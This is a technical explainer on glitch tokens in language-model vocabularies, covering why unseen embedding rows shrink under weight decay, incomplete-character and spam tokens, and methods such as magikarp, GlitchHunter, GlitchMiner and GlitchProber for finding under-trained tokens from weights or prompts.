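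Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. With AdamW, the usual training algorithm, a row that gets no gradient is simply multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda$ each time, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. After $T$ steps at a constant learning rate, the length of the row is

$$\|e^{(T)}\| = \|e^{(0)}\|\,(1-\eta\lambda)^T$$

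With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00003. After 100,000 steps, the row has shrunk to $(1-0.00003)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 5\%$ of its starting length, halving about every 23,000 steps.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked the formula on OLMoE, a model whose training text is public. Under its training settings, an unseen row should shrink by a factor of about $e^{26}$ to $e^{27}$, to a few trillionths of its starting length. The model has 251 rows close to zero, and 250 of them have lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². None of the 251 tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the training text, and every token that did occur had a row between 0.11 and 0.60 long.

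The gap between the two groups is so wide because a single appearance of a token can change its row substantially. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradients for that weight, so the first gradient after a long period without any causes a normal-sized step even if the gradient is tiny. Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text with a modified rule for limiting large gradients, and its near-zero rows grew from below 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a median of 0.010 after their tokens appeared.

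But decay continues between appearances. If the tokens from StarCoder2's Java file occurred in just one training step, then at the rates in the example only 5% of what their rows had learned would remain 100,000 steps later. *TIDE* (2026) also calculates that a token that occurs once accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth of the gradient signal of a very common one, though AdamW's rescaling makes the rows' movement less unequal than that.

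Some models have no near-zero rows because their unseen rows do not decay towards zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply weight decay only to rows in use at that step, the first OLMo models had no weight decay, and OLMo 2 exempts its embeddings.

The amount of shrinkage affects what the model receives. Most current models rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it, with a small constant in the formula to prevent division by zero. If a row of 4,096 numbers has shrunk from length 1 to 0.05 and the constant is 10⁻⁶, the rescaled vector has about 60% of the standard size, so the first layer gets a fairly strong but meaningless signal. A row of length 10⁻¹² stays practically zero after rescaling. Liu and colleagues show that in that case, the first layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, fills the position with information from earlier tokens. The model probably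 processes the sentence almost as if the token were missing.

### What training does to an unused output row

Output rows get a gradient at every step, whether or not their tokens occur. For one prediction, the error is $-\log p$ of the correct next token. Its gradient with respect to the score of token $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Since the score is $z_i = h \cdot u_i$, the gradient for the output row is

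$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

In the earlier example with three entries, the probabilities were 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. If the first token is correct, the three rows get gradients of −0.295$h$, +0.26$h$ and +0.035$h$. Training moves each row against its gradient, so the first row moves towards $h$ and the other two move away from it.

A token that never occurs is never the correct one, so its gradient is always $p_i h$. With the simplest training method, which multiplies each gradient by the learning rate and subtracts it, the row after $T$ steps is

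$$u_i^{(T)} = u_i^{(0)} - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{i,t}\,h_t$$

The states $h_t$ differ from one prediction to the next, but their average is not zero, so the pushes build up in the direction opposite to the average state. All unseen tokens get nearly the same pushes and drift the same way, which lets the model give them all very low scores at once.

With the simple method, the push fades because it is proportional to $p_i$, which falls as the row moves away. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that this does not hold for every training method. The paper's simplest model gives each token a single score and ignores context. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient and takes steps of fixed size $\eta$, so the score of an unseen token drops by exactly $\eta$ at each step. At a learning rate of $\eta = 0.0003$, that comes to 30 points in 100,000 steps, though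 part of the drop is common to many tokens and cancels out in the softmax.

Rare tokens that do occur can also end up with too little probability. Kar calculates this for RMSProp, a close relative of AdamW, and a token that appears at regular intervals. The result depends on

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB}$$

where $q$ is the token's frequency, $B$ is the number of tokens per step and $\beta_2$ controls how long the method remembers the size of past gradients. At $\kappa = 1$ the model gives the token 77% of the probability that its frequency warrants, and at $\kappa = 10$ only 3%. With $\beta_2$ at 0.95 and 4,096 tokens per step, $\kappa$ reaches 10 for a token that makes up about 1.2 millionths of the text. Large training runs use millions of tokens per step, which lowers that frequency threshold in proportion, and Kar tested the theory only on very small models.

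Separate tables can therefore leave a token with a near-zero input row and a normal-sized output row. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 reachable tokens with near-zero input rows, and 92% of them had output rows at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary's median. Methods that find under-trained tokens from a model's weights use short input rows or output rows that point in the shared direction.

### Tied embeddings

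In a tied table, the gradient from the output side keeps an unseen token's row from shrinking to nothing. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 repositories of open models and found at least one reachable token with a row shorter than 10⁻⁶ in 67 of the 190 untied models, but none in the 101 tied models.

The embedding rows of unseen tokens all drift in the same direction, so the model has little to distinguish these tokens by when it reads them. This may be part of why davinci-instruct-beta, when asked for one glitch token, sometimes wrote another.

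### Tokens that end in the middle of a character

Some entries fail even though they appeared often in training. These include tokens that contain an incomplete character, which merging bytes can produce. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted 1,224 of these tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary and 2,956 in Command R's.

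One example is "ट能", a letter of the Indian Devanagari script followed by a Chinese character. The tokenizer splits it into E0 A4, the first two bytes of the Devanagari letter, and 9F E8 83 BD, which is that letter's last byte plus the whole Chinese character. The first token normally comes before a byte that completes some Indian letter, and the second normally comes after an unfinished character from another script. The model is trained on both tokens, but hardly ever on the two together.

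To separate this problem from under-training, Jang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each vocabulary by how well trained their embeddings looked and discarded the lower half. From the rest, they made as many as 100 pairs per model that mix two scripts. They compared these with pairs of complete tokens of similar rank, and counted a failure only if the model could not repeat the string in any of four prompts. They also split the mixed strings by hand at the character boundaries and tested them again.

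| Model | Mixed pairs that fail | Pairs of complete tokens that fail | Mixed pairs that fail after splitting by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

Splitting the strings at character boundaries reduces failures in four of the five models, even though the tokenizer would never produce that split and it gives the model more tokens to copy. The incomplete tokens are therefore the likely cause in those four. Command R does no better with the split, and Jang and colleagues could not explain why. EXAONE still fails on half of the strings and also on a fifth of the ordinary pairs, so part of its trouble seems to be with strange strings in general.

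Developers can avoid many of these entries, but *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level vocabulary smaller than the whole of Unicode either misses some characters or allows sequences that are not valid text.

### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Chinese speakers noticed advertising phrases in its new vocabulary. According to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*, more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites. Experts in the report, which the AI Incident Database also carries, blamed poor data cleaning and filtering.

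Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had experts label every token of more than two Chinese characters. They classified 773, or 46.6%, as polluted. Of these, 459 concern online gambling (for example, "天天中彩票", "win the lottery every day") and 219 are pornographic. The vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 has no polluted tokens, and that of DeepSeek-V3 has 17.

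These entries are faulty even though their phrases were common in the tokenizer's training text. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0% of the normal long Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of the polluted ones, and it explained 88.0% of the normal tokens but 43.7% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the phrases into smaller tokens, repeated all of them.

OpenAI may have removed the spam after building the tokenizer, which would make this another mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's training text. Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the spam was still there in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, but not in the later stages that teach it to answer users. They found that the models tend to respond to a polluted token with other, related spam. This supports their explanation for at least some of the tokens, because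 an embedding row that never received a gradient could not have learned which phrases belong together. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* also concludes that GPT-5's training data included phrases from adult websites, based partly on the length of embedding rows in OpenAI's open models. A commenter objected that row length reflects many things, and that treating short rows as unseen assumes a particular kind of weight decay and untied embeddings.

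A small share of the text can create such entries. GPT-4o's vocabulary includes the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress as a token with the ID 185,946, along with three fragments of the name. Zhang and colleagues mixed web pages related to the name into the Pile at a ratio of 0.5% and built a new tokenizer, where the name got the ID 181,497. Without OpenAI's data, they cannot confirm that GPT-4o's text had the same proportion.

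### Which cause to check first

The first four checks below take minutes and need only the tokenizer. The others need a search engine, the tokenizer's training text or a second model. An entry can have more than one cause. For example, a piece of the Java string in StarCoder2 is a fragment and also comes from a single document.

| Check | What it looks like | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode the entry and tokenize the result again | A different ID comes back, as with Command R's emoji | A manual addition that conflicts with the tokenizer's rules |
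| | The entry has stray bytes and does not decode to text | An incomplete character; test it with its usual neighbours as well as unusual ones |
| 2. Search the vocabulary for a longer entry that contains it, especially one with a nearby ID | "FFIRMED" and "AFFIRMED" | A fragment |
| 3. Display the invisible characters | A carriage return, a tab or a stray "n" before a capital letter | Different cleaning of the two texts |
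| 4. See whether it is a single character | An archaic character or an unused Korean syllable | A list of characters added by hand |
| 5. Look the string up with a search engine | Gambling or pornography sites | Spam in the tokenizer's text |
| 6. Count the documents that contain it, if the tokenizer's text is public | All or nearly all occurrences are in one file | A single repetitive document |
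| 7. Test it in a model that uses the same tokenizer but learned from other text | One model repeats it and the other fails | Training text that differs from the tokenizer's text |

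## Scanning a vocabulary through the model's weights

The checks above start from an entry that someone already suspects. Finding the suspects is harder, because a vocabulary may have 50,000 to 260,000 entries and asking a model to repeat every one can take hours. But a lack of training is detectable in the embedding tables, so a short program can rank the whole vocabulary from the weights, and only the most suspect entries then need a prompt. Land and Bartolo developed a procedure for this in 2024 and published the code as the package magikarp. It works only on models whose weights anyone can download.

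### The procedure

1. Sort the entries. The program sets aside unreachable entries and those that contain part of a character, because a typed prompt cannot present either kind on its own. It lists special tokens separately.
2. Score the remaining entries from the weights. The score depends on whether the model ties its embeddings.
3. Take the 2% of entries that look least trained, and give the model three prompts that push it to repeat each one.
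4. Confirm an entry as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in all three prompts.

The score only determines which entries to test on the model. An unreliable score can miss bad entries, but it does not cause good ones to be labeled bad, because that label depends on how the model behaves in the test.

### Untied models: the length of the input row

If the model has separate input and output tables, the score is the length of the token's input row $e_i$:

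$$s_i = \|e_i\| = \sqrt{e_{i1}^2 + e_{i2}^2 + \dots + e_{id}^2}$$

Suppose each row has only three numbers. A token with the row (0.6, −0.3, 0.2) has a length of $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04} = 0.7$, and one with the row (0.02, −0.01, 0.02) has a length of $\sqrt{0.0009} = 0.03$. The second token ranks first among the suspected glitch tokens, because weight decay shrinks the input row of a token that never occurs in the training data.

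### Tied models: the direction of the output row

In a tied table, length is a poor guide, but the rows of unseen tokens drift in much the same direction, so a row that points that way is suspicious. To find the direction, Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of tokens that certainly never occurred in training and average their rows:

$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u_r$$

The score is the cosine distance between this average and the token's own row:

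$$c_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

A cosine distance of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 means they are at right angles, and 2 means they point in opposite directions.

If two reference tokens have the rows (−3, 5, 1) and (−3, 3, −1), their average is (−3, 4, 0), which has a length of 5. A token with the row (−4, 4, 2) has a length of 6 and a dot product of 28 with the average, so its distance is $1 - 28/30 = 0.07$. A token with the row (2, 1, −2) has a length of 3 and a dot product of −2, so its distance is $1 + 2/15 = 1.13$. The first token is clearly more suspect because it is much closer to the average, but the length score would wrongly rank the second as more suspect because its row is half as long.

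The direction score also works on untied models, because their output rows drift too. Vector length is more convenient for these models because it needs no reference tokens.

### Finding reference tokens

The choice of reference tokens matters. Suppose the second one had received some training and its row were (2, 1, −2). The average would be (−0.5, 3, −0.5), the suspect's distance would rise from 0.07 to 0.30, and the ordinary token's would fall from 1.13 to 0.68. In a real vocabulary, with thousands of tokens in between, a shift like this could push many under-trained entries out of the worst 2%.

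Some models come with good candidates for reference tokens. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) used the magikarp package on three open models for code. Google's CodeGemma has reserved entries marked as unused. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Coder has more rows in its table than entries in its vocabulary, so the surplus rows belong to no token. For StarCoder2, they relied on unused tokens that Land and Bartolo had documented. Bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 can also serve as references. For a tied model from an unfamiliar family, one can guess a reference token, see which tokens the first prompts confirm, and run the scan again with those as references.

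A developer can plan for this by reserving tokens that never appear in the training text. Chizhov and colleagues reserved three in each vocabulary when they trained their own models, which had 100 million parameters. The reserved tokens are useful because their rows drift along with those of the other unseen tokens. Chizhov and colleagues instead explain that the rows do not change during training, which cannot be right for their models because these tie the input and output embeddings.

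### Checking the scores against training data

OLMo's developers published its training data, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurred in it and compare the counts with the scores. The counts and scores were related across about ten orders of magnitude in token frequency.

The scores also predicted the model's failures. The worst-scored 2% of OLMo v1.7 7B's vocabulary contained 92% of the tokens that failed the full test. If the failures had been spread evenly, that 2% would have contained about four of them. Finding the remaining 8% took 49 times as many prompts. The choice of score made little difference, as another score confirmed 178 failing tokens.

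As a different check, Chizhov and colleagues built an ordinary BPE vocabulary from 36,052 code files and counted how many software repositories contained each merged token. Most of the tokens found in unusually few repositories scored close to the reserved tokens. These included "PHPFHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants", which came from a single PHP repository, and "chordie", from a repository named guitartools.

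Some tokens that occurred in many repositories scored just as badly, such as "perty", "verride" and "urrent", which are fragments of "property", "override" and "current". Scanning the weights found these tokens, which a count of the projects containing each string would have missed.

### How many entries the scan finds

Land and Bartolo (2024) typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as under-trained. Their procedure cannot find more than 2%, because it prompts the model with only that share of the vocabulary. This limit hardly matters for most models, but in Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tested tokens (83%) failed, compared with 18% in OLMo. When most of the tested tokens fail, many just beyond the cutoff would probably fail too, so 2,450 is a minimum.

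The scan hit the same limit on the small model that Chizhov and colleagues trained with ordinary BPE, where 640 of the 646 tested tokens failed. In another experiment, they deleted entries from that vocabulary, starting with the ones that looked least trained, and the first 2,000 deletions did not affect how compactly the tokenizer encoded text. This suggests that the problem extended to about 2,000 entries, three times as many as the scan tested. With their best modified tokenizer, only 44 of 646 tokens failed, so testing 2% of the vocabulary was enough in that case.

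Someone running the scan can easily get around this limit by testing the candidates in order, starting with the most suspicious, and continuing past 2% until failures become rare. For a small model, it may be simplest to test every token. This takes about 4 to 11 hours, based on the timings in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) for eight models with up to 13 billion parameters.

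For the three existing code models, Chizhov and colleagues classified the most suspicious 2% by type:

| Type of entry | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | CodeGemma 7B | StarCoder2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Latin words or characters | 92.9% | 60.9% | 2.6% |
| Variable or function names, whole or in part | 0.1% | 1.2% | 44.0% |
| Other Latin words | 2.2% | 9.5% | 24.7% |
| Punctuation | 4.1% | 10.2% | 12.2% |
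| Latin words in capitals | 0.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Everything else | 0.7% | 17.0% | 7.8% |

These tokens are candidates, not confirmed failures. The 2% cutoff selects the same share of a vocabulary whether it is good or bad, so the table shows where to look for failures but can't show which model has the worst problem. Qwen2.5 Coder and CodeGemma have vocabularies of about 151,000 and 262,000 entries, with room for many writing systems, and their suspects are mostly non-Latin. StarCoder2 has 49,000 entries, built mainly from code, and its suspects are mostly code fragments.

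### When the scores mislead

The length score is less reliable in models without weight decay, where unseen input rows keep their starting length. If each row has 4,096 numbers initialized with a standard deviation of 0.02, every row starts with a length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{4096} = 1.28$, give or take 1%. If training makes the other rows longer than that, the unseen tokens are still the shortest. If it leaves many of them shorter, the unseen tokens fall in the middle of the ranking, and the shortest 2% are ordinary tokens. The same can happen in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, whose weight decay skips unused rows.

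A histogram of all the row lengths helps here, because unseen rows form a narrow spike whatever their length. The other solution is to use the direction score.

Even with weight decay, a token may be well trained on one side only. A marker that opens every document is always in the input but never the next token to predict, so its input row is well trained while its output row is treated like that of an unseen token. Such a token would pass the length score, yet the model would hardly ever write it. The opposite also happens, as in the untied models where Liu and colleagues found near-zero input rows paired with output rows of normal size.

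In OpenAI's open-weight models, a scan for short input rows can miss spam phrases. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* plots the length of every row in the embedding table and finds about 936 very short ones, centred at a length of about 2. Nearly all of these are reserved special tokens and single bytes, including F5 to FF. Many of the longest rows outside plain English text belong to Chinese gambling and adult-site phrases, or to words in Abkhaz, Thai and other languages.

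Some of these long rows belong to tokens that the models handle badly. The post reports a test in which several OpenAI models had to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and name their language. The models failed on many of them, while Claude 4, included as a control, always answered correctly. The post does not settle why the rows are long. Testing only the shortest rows would have turned up several hundred harmless reserved entries and none of the spam.

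It is therefore safer to compute both scores where possible and test the worst entries from each. Chizhov and colleagues similarly combine two measures. For every token, they calculate the ordinary distance to the reference tokens, which depends on vector length, and the cosine distance, which does not. They then rank tokens by how close both distances are to zero.

### GlitchHunter: looking for clusters

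Li and colleagues developed GlitchHunter, a method that needs no reference tokens. It relies on their finding that glitch tokens tend to have embeddings close to one another.

GlitchHunter first links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours. Each link gets a weight that falls with distance:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between tokens $i$ and $j$, $\rho_i$ is the distance from token $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ adjusts the scale to how crowded the area around token $i$ is. If the nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.2 and $\sigma_i$ is 0.3, its link has a weight of 1, and a link to a token at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$.

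The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, then divides the tokens into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. GlitchHunter prompts the model with a random 5% of each group, drops the groups that seem clean, and rebuilds the network from the tokens that are left. It repeats this until no more groups drop out. (The published algorithm keeps a group if its share of glitch tokens is at least a threshold, and Li and colleagues set the threshold to 0. Taken literally, that would keep every group, so the program presumably requires at least one failure.)

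On eight models, 99.4% of the tokens that GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens, and it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens. It used about a quarter as many prompt and output tokens as testing the whole vocabulary. The paper gives an average time of 73 minutes, against 365 for the full test, but the times it lists for the eight models average 83.

Li and colleagues also tried k-means, the method that had led Rumbelow and Watkins to their first glitch tokens. In the cluster nearest the centre of the embeddings, only 30% of the tokens were glitch tokens, and these made up 24% of all glitch tokens. This is further evidence that distance from the centre is a poor test.

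The misses come at least partly from the sampling. GlitchHunter tests five tokens in a group of 100. If 10 of the 100 are glitch tokens, there is a 58% chance that the sample contains none of them, and GlitchHunter would drop the whole group. If 50 are glitch tokens, the chance is only 3%. The method therefore finds dense clusters well but tends to miss scattered cases, such as a single username in a group of ordinary names.

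GlitchHunter's 63% cannot be compared directly with the 92% that Land and Bartolo's score achieved on OLMo, because Li and colleagues use a much broader test, with the same three tasks as Tang and colleagues. In Llama-2-7b-chat, their figures imply about 2,300 glitch tokens, or 7% of the vocabulary, far more than a 2% cut could find. Many of those may be well-trained tokens that fail only the counting task, and there is no reason to expect such tokens to have unusual embeddings. Even so, prompting the model with 2% of the vocabulary takes much less work than running GlitchHunter, which uses a quarter of the effort of a full scan. GlitchHunter therefore makes most sense when there are no reliable reference tokens or when the broader kind of failure matters.

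### Singular vectors of the output table

A more recent method examines only the output table and was designed to show what a model learned, as well as what it missed. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table $W$ as a product of three simpler ones:

$$W = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, sorted by $S_k$, which measures how much of the table lies along direction $k$. The entry $U_{ik}$ gives token $i$'s share of that amount. Five lines of code compute this and list the 20 tokens with the highest values for each of the first 30 directions. When the model's final state $h$ points along one of these directions, the listed tokens' scores rise the most.

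In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction brings up punctuation and short common words, and later ones bring up groups of words such as "VALID", "REQUIRED" and "OPTION". In Gemma-2-2B, the first direction brings up old spellings such as "itſelf" and "Monſieur". Several of Qwen2.5-1.5B's most uniform groups consist of Korean characters. Both the base Qwen model and the version trained to follow instructions also have groups with words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print.

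Miyashita concludes that such groups reflect text that was over-represented in the training data, the opposite of what causes glitch tokens. This is doubtful for Gemma, because $S_k$ can be large regardless of how often the tokens occur. Its square is the sum over all tokens of $(w_i \cdot v_k)^2$, where $w_i$ is token $i$'s output row and $v_k$ is the direction, so $S_k$ is large when many long rows point the same way. For example, 5,000 parallel rows of length 1 give $S_k = \sqrt{5000} \approx 71$, while one row of length 1 for a very common word adds at most 1 to the square.

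Gemma ties its embeddings, and unseen tokens in a tied table form just such a group of parallel rows. The rows of the 20 old spellings at the top of Gemma's first direction are almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Land and Bartolo also found German words with "ſ" among Gemma's under-trained tokens. The old spellings may therefore dominate the table because the model hardly ever saw them. Comparing their rows with those of Gemma's reserved unused tokens would quickly settle whether this is the reason.

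The Korean groups in Qwen could have a similar origin, since Alibaba added unused syllables to the vocabulary. This explanation fits the offensive words less well. The average similarity between rows in those groups is below 0.20, so Miyashita may be right about them.

Anyone who tries the five lines of code should also list the tokens with the lowest values, because the code shows only one end of each direction. Which end it shows is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of matching columns of $U$ and $V$ leaves the product unchanged.

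For glitch tokens, Miyashita proposes a separate score, the Weighted Projection Score:

$$\text{WPS}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} S_k\,|U_{ik}|$$

A token is a candidate if its score is more than two standard deviations below the average. Since $S_k U_{ik}$ equals $w_i \cdot v_k$, the score is the sum of the absolute values of the output row's components along the $d$ directions, while the row's length is the square root of the sum of their squares. A row with components 3 and 4 has a score of 7 and a length of 5. The score therefore roughly measures the row's length, and sorting by length would probably give a similar list without any decomposition.

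The cut-off flagged 9,819 tokens in GPT-OSS-120B (4.9% of the vocabulary), 5,543 in Gemma-2-2B (2.2%) and 5,885 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (3.9%). Miyashita has not measured how many of these tokens are glitch tokens or how many glitch tokens the score misses.

The GPT-OSS list is the most convincing. The average score is 9.95, but reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary score about 0.63, and a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases scores just above them, at about 0.87. Similar spam had unusually long rows in the other scan of OpenAI's open models. If that scan measured the input table, as its author's description suggests, these phrases look almost like reserved entries on the model's output side but have some of its longest input rows.

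The other two lists are harder to use. Gemma's lowest scores belong mainly to single plain characters and control characters, which Miyashita takes to be redundant entries. If the old spellings are unseen tokens, their long parallel rows would give them high scores, and the method would miss them. In Qwen, a large group of tokens has almost exactly the same minimum score, about 3.01 against an average of 29.23. The group includes Arabic diacritics and isolated Chinese characters, but also the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". A multilingual model has probably seen such common words, but the tokenizer may seldom produce those particular entries. Asking the model to repeat the words would help show whether the tokens are under-trained, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

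## Testing tokens by prompting the model

Prompting a model with a token shows how the model handles it, while the weights give only indirect evidence. Prompting is also the main method for testing models whose weights are private. The result depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and on how many wrong answers the tester requires before calling a token a glitch token. This is the main reason published glitch rates range from 0.1% to 20% of a vocabulary.

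### Repeating, spelling and counting

Li and colleagues, who developed GlitchHunter, wrote the three tests that later studies have adopted in whole or in part. The model has to repeat a string, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and state its length. Each prompt begins with worked examples, including "Hello" and "215". It also supplies the first words of the answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string:", so the model only has to complete it and is less likely to refuse.

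| Task | Correct answer for "Hello" | A wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Hello | "abcabcabcabc" for "ennettuna" |
| Spelling | H-e-l-l-o | "k-u-t-s-z-t-u-s" for "usztus" |
| Length | 5 | 3 for "Kapunoang", which has 9 letters |

A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The glitch score is the total with a minus sign:

$$C(t) = -(\text{repetition} + \text{spelling} + \text{length})$$

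A token is a glitch token if $C(t) \geq -2$, which means the model got at least one of the three answers wrong. A model that gets all three right for "Hello" scores −3, so "Hello" is a normal token. If the model spells and repeats the word correctly but gives its length as 4, the score is −2 and "Hello" is a glitch token.

Li and colleagues tested seven models at temperature 0 and repeated each test five times. They labelled 7,895 (4.3%) of the 182,517 entries in the models' three tokenizers as glitch tokens.

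### Varying the prompts

A model can fail on a single wording of a prompt for reasons unrelated to the token. GlitchQuiz, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) presented in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, keeps the three tasks but adds more versions of the prompts. Its design draws on how people learn a language.

The same group's later work on GlitchPatch applied strict pass rules to the GlitchQuiz tasks. The model must repeat a string byte for byte, spell its characters in the right order, and give the correct number of Unicode characters. If an entry is not valid text, the model must list and count its bytes.

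For GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts, four for each task. The repetition prompts include pulling the string out of a sentence, choosing it from a list, and assigning it to the label A and then asking what A stands for. The spelling prompts include listing the letters backwards and naming the letter at a given position. These prompts are closer to real use than plain repetition is, because a model working with documents or programs seldom has to simply echo a string.

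Adding prompts can raise or lower the number of tokens flagged, depending on how the results are combined. Suppose a model gets each prompt wrong 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the token, and that these errors are independent. With three prompts, a rule that flags a token for any failure would flag $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$ of healthy tokens, while a rule that requires failure on all three would flag $0.05^3 = 0.0125\%$. In a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, the first rule would wrongly flag about 18,300 tokens and the second about 16. Real errors are not independent, so the actual gap is smaller, but a test that flags more tokens is not necessarily better, because the extra tokens may be healthy.

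### GlitchMiner: looking where the model is least certain

Prompting a model with its whole vocabulary is slow, and a scan of the weights can miss tokens whose embeddings look normal. Wu and colleagues designed GlitchMiner to search for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write next. It asks the model to repeat a token $t$ and supplies the answer up to the opening quotation mark, so the next token should be $t$ itself. The model's uncertainty is the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

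$$H(t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid h(t)) \log p(v \mid h(t))$$

Here $h(t)$ is the prompt containing $t$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is 1.39.

Computing the entropy of every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary, so GlitchMiner estimates it for tokens close to one it has already measured, $t_c$:

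$$\hat{H}(t) = H(t_c) + \nabla_e H(t_c)^\top (e_t - e_{t_c})$$

The gradient $\nabla_e H(t_c)$ shows how the entropy would change with small changes to the input row of $t_c$. If $t_c$ has an entropy of 1.2 and a gradient of (2, −1), and a neighbour's row differs by (0.1, −0.1), the estimate is $1.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5$. One gradient calculation thus gives estimates for all the neighbours. The search goes as follows:

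1. Remove special tokens, unreachable entries and entries that do not decode to text. Start from the token with the shortest embedding row.
2. Find the 32 untested tokens with the nearest embeddings and estimate their entropy.
3. Take the eight with the highest estimates and ask the model to repeat each one, using three different prompts. Record a glitch token only if the model's top choice is wrong every time.
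4. Measure the actual entropy of the eight, move to the one with the highest, and return to step 2.

The estimates are reliable only over short distances. When Wu and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood, GlitchMiner generally found fewer glitch tokens. The starting point made little difference, since random starts gave similar results.

Wu and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral families. They let each method propose 2,000 tokens and counted how many were glitch tokens by the rule in step 3. These are six of the ten models and the overall average:

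| Model | magikarp | GlitchHunter | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 186 | 126 | 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 935 | 56 | 1,164 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 130 | 19 | 302 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 983 | 45 | 1,089 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 496 | 44 | 516 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,893 | 180 | 1,839 |
| Average of all ten | 886 | 83 | 980 |

On average, GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo's magikarp, but the first three models in the table account for about four-fifths of that gain. The two methods found nearly the same number in most of the other models, and magikarp found more on Qwen2.5. With only 1,000 proposals, magikarp also found more on Llama-3.1-8B, 664 to 568. Since magikarp ranks the vocabulary without running the model, it makes sense to use magikarp first and try GlitchMiner on models where magikarp finds little.

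GlitchMiner can also miss tokens that a model gets wrong with high confidence. ChatGPT reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", and an answer that consistent probably has low entropy, so the search would reach such a token late, if at all.

### GlitchProber: a classifier on the model's activations

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, looked for signs of glitch tokens in a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. In Llama-2-7b-chat, they found that the activations of glitch tokens were more scattered than those of normal tokens. The difference was largest in layers 19 to 31 of the model's 32. Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct showed similar differences.

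The detector learns this difference from a random 10% of the vocabulary. It prompts the model to repeat each token and labels the token according to the answer. It also records two kinds of activation from selected layers: the attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token, and values from the part of the layer that processes each position separately. Principal component analysis, which summarises many related numbers in a few, reduces each record to 75 numbers. A support vector machine, a simple classifier, then learns a boundary between the two groups.

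The detector applies this boundary to the other 90% of the vocabulary, prompts the model to repeat each token that falls on the glitch side, and reports only those the model fails to repeat. Its precision is 100% because this is the same test that defines a glitch token.

Across five models, GlitchProber found an average of 64.47% of glitch tokens, against 26.52% for GlitchHunter. Zhang and colleagues also report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86. That score is inconsistent with a recall of 64.47%, which would give an F1 score of at most 0.78 even with 100% precision.

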